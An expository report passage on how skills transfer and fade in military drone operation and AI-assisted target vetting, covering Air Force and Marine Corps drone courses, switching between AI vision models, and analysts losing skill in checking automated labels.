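The Air Force created a separate career for drone pilots largely because it was running out of pilots. In 2005 its training command planned a course that would have sent people with no flying experience straight to basic Predator training after 25 hours of flight screening. Conventional pilots flew another 90 hours in a trainer and up to 119 in a more specialised aircraft. The new recruits would have had far fewer than the 150 to 200 flying hours that had proved adequate in the simulator, so the Predator course would have had to make up the difference.

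The Air Force dropped the plan in January 2007. One squadron commander had already complained about borrowing pilots for three years at a time: "All my experience walks out the door." Hawley made much the same complaint about Patriot crews.

By September 2008 the shortage was so bad that General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, began sending 100 new pilots a year straight to drones and started a trial with people who had no pilot training, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs*. StrategyPage's *Intelligence* (2010) reports that the first class of officers who were not already military pilots graduated in 2009 after only 18 hours at the controls of an aircraft. Drone pilots eventually got their own training programme and no longer had to start on conventional aircraft.

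The new career shows that non-pilots can do the job, but not how well they do it compared with pilots. Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Annotated Bibliography (1990*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describe a lack of good measures of drone pilots' performance. They also summarise a study that followed drone pilots' ratings for three years. Some aptitudes, such as perceptual speed, predicted the first year's ratings, but none predicted performance over the whole period, whereas two personality traits, conscientiousness and neuroticism, did. A test that helps in choosing recruits may therefore be a poor guide to their performance three years later.

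Many Predator accidents involved problems that flying hours alone might not prevent. In *Training Interventions to Reduce Predator Crew Errors*, Montijo, Kaiser and colleagues (2010) found that poor crew coordination, narrowed attention and wrong priorities were common factors, and built training to address them. Pilots may have met these problems before, but a pilot used to flying alone still has to learn to work with a sensor operator.

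### What newer drone courses take for granted

In December 2025 the US Marine Corps announced six trial courses for small drones, all open to Marines of any occupational specialty. Soldier Systems' *USMC Releases Message Regarding Approved Training Requirements for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* reproduces the order.

| Course | Preparation required | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Drone Operator | An online module and 20 simulator hours | 80 hours |
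| Attack Drone Operator | Certification as a basic operator | 120 hours |
| Payload Specialist, who arms the drones | None | 40 hours |
| Attack Drone Leader | Rank of sergeant or above | 16 hours |
| Attack Drone Instructor | Attack operator and payload certifications, 100 simulator hours and 25 hours of live flight | 80 hours |
| Payload Specialist Instructor | Certification as a payload specialist | In development |

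A clerk and a helicopter pilot therefore start with the same requirements, and each needs 220 hours of simulator and course time to become an attack drone operator. Marines with earlier drone experience can apply for an exception, and regional training centres may certify them against a performance checklist. This is sensible because the Corps can check whether the old skill has carried over.

The Corps is more willing to assume that skills carry over from one drone to another. It wants to teach skills that work on any platform, and a basic certificate covers many models bought outside its long-term programmes. Trainees practise in "acro" mode, in which the drone does not level itself, before flying both manual and stabilised models. Moving from the harder controls to the easier ones is probably safe, but someone who has trained only on a stabilised drone could crash a manual one within seconds.

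The leader's course relies more on skill carrying over from other roles. It lasts two days, does not require the leader to have flown a drone, and authorises graduates to plan attack-drone missions. A sergeant's knowledge of tactics should carry over well. But a sergeant who has never flown a drone may not know what an operator can make out through a narrow camera view, and could ask for an identification that the operator cannot make.

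The Marines' order requires people to complete each course under a certified instructor, but it sets no pass mark and no date for retesting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Job Qualification Standard* (2023) for people who defend bases against small drones is stricter. Every operator must first complete training on a particular system, then learn the shared core tasks and the drills for that type of system. The systems include hand-held jammers, a laser weapon and a special round for a 12-gauge shotgun, so it isn't safe to assume that skill with one carries over to the others.

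Trainees pass a task if they can do it without help, using the written instructions. A third party must certify them, and they must recertify after a break of more than 366 days. The Air Force assumes that core skills carry over but that skill with each system needs a new check. This is a good model for AI products, though a pass-or-fail result does not record how fast someone works or how many false alarms they accept.

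### From imagery analysis to target vetting

No published study appears to have measured how far skill in imagery analysis carries over to vetting targets. The two jobs share some important skills, such as recognising vehicles and buildings and noticing the date of an image. Vetting also requires tracing where each report came from and deciding whether two sources are independent. In the harbour case, an imagery analyst might recognise the truck correctly but fail to notice that two reports of a "launcher" both came from the same computer-vision label.

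The Air Force had a similar problem when it used image analysts as drone sensor operators. According to StrategyPage, the analysts lacked a sense of the tactical meaning of what they saw, so the service changed their training. The source is a news report rather than a study, but the problem it describes is what the theory of shared elements would predict.

An average transfer score could hide this problem. Suppose newcomers need 20 hours to learn identification and another 20 to learn how to check sources. Experienced imagery analysts need only five hours for identification but still need 20 for sources. Their overall transfer is:

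(40 − 25) ÷ 40 × 100 = 37.5 percent

If a school shortened both halves of the course by 37.5 percent, each would last 12.5 hours. The analysts would get 7.5 unnecessary hours of identification training and miss 7.5 hours of source-checking training that they needed. Schools should measure how much skill carries over for each part of a job before deciding what training experienced people can skip.

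### From one AI product to another

Switching AI products is a likely cause of negative transfer, because the new product may make different errors behind the same screen. Maven's users faced this possibility when the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude.

Suppose an analyst has learned that a vision model often mistakes refrigerated trucks for launchers. Of every 100 "launcher" labels it puts on box-shaped vehicles near a harbour, 60 are wrong, so she rejects them all and is right 60 times. Then the developers replace the model with one that gets only ten of these labels wrong. If she keeps rejecting them all, she will be right ten times in 100, while a newcomer who accepts every label will be right 90 times. The experience that helped her with the old model would then make her less accurate than the newcomer.

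No published experiments seem to have tested this kind of switch among targeting staff. The closest evidence is the Berlin life-support experiment, in which practice with missed alarms did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis from the same aid. Commanders should not expect such practice to protect people using a different product.

Airlines deal with similar changes through "differences training", which teaches pilots what is new when they move between variants of an aircraft. McCarley and Wickens cite this approach when discussing how inconsistent drone controls could cause errors. When a targeting unit changed an AI model, its analysts could similarly study the new model's typical errors and judge a set of its labels, instead of repeating the whole course. The set could include the kinds of images that the old model handled poorly but the new one handles well. For a minor update,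 developers could first run both models on the same images and call analysts back for training only if the pattern of errors had changed much.

### From office AI tools to targeting

Using a chatbot to write emails shares few elements with approving a target. Office users do learn to phrase questions clearly and may discover that a fluent answer can be false. They also get fairly quick feedback, since a colleague will probably notice a wrong date in an invitation, whereas a targeteer may never find out that a summary left out a report about civilians.

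Habits that save time in an office could be dangerous in targeting. If a chatbot's drafts are nearly always good enough, skimming them is reasonable, but after a year of this a person may skim target summaries too. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens to military staff. People with moderate AI experience switched more often in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, which is a reason for caution, although the survey did not separate office use from other experience.

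For now, a force would be wise not to count office AI use toward certification for targeting. The downside is small, because anyone whose skill does carry over should pass the test quickly.

### When software takes over the practice

People can also lose skill within the same job when they stop practising a task, a decline known as skill fade. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of many studies and found large losses after a year without practice. Skill declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that depended on accuracy than on those that depended on speed. Checking a machine's label is a mental task that depends on accuracy, so it is among the tasks more vulnerable to skill fade.

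In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Analysts in an automated targeting cell could develop a similar weakness if they still know how to measure a roof but have become slower to notice that they are looking at the wrong building.

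Medicine is a closer comparison because doctors, like imagery analysts, use computer vision to find things in images. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths called adenomas. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Even so, a drop of about a fifth is a good reason to test imagery analysts without AI.

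Some trainees may never gain the skill. *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training* (2012), a Colorado State University thesis, found that trainees who had help from automation in a Predator simulator did worse on a later, unfamiliar landing test. Trainees who never gained the skill would need a longer course than the refresher a veteran needs.

Good software can hide the loss from commanders. Suppose it is right 90 percent of the time and an analyst catches 40 percent of its errors without rejecting any correct answers. The final accuracy is:

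0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.94

If the share of errors the analyst catches falls from 40 to 30 percent, final accuracy falls only to 93 percent. If an upgrade then makes the software 95 percent accurate, final accuracy rises to 96.5 percent. The unit's results are now better than before, even though the analyst has become worse at catching the software's errors.

People do not need to preserve every skill that software replaces. Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, takes off and lands automatically. Pilots of the Hunter and the Pioneer stood outside and landed them by remote control. Take-off and landing errors made up 67 percent of the Hunter's accidents linked to human factors and 78 percent of the Pioneer's. Requiring people to keep landing such drones by hand would preserve the skill, but it would also mean accepting crashes.

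Operators need to retain the skills to recognise a wrong output and to take over when the software fails. Hawley and Mares argue that technology can amplify expertise but cannot replace it. An analyst who never has to identify a launcher unaided may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to check the software's identifications before approving them.

A unit could guard against this by removing the AI labels from a small sample of images each week and having analysts identify the vehicles themselves. It could record their scores and retrain them when the scores dropped instead of waiting for a yearly deadline. The scores would also show a decline in skill among analysts who approve AI labels every working day, which the time limits for collateral damage analysts and counter-drone operators would not.
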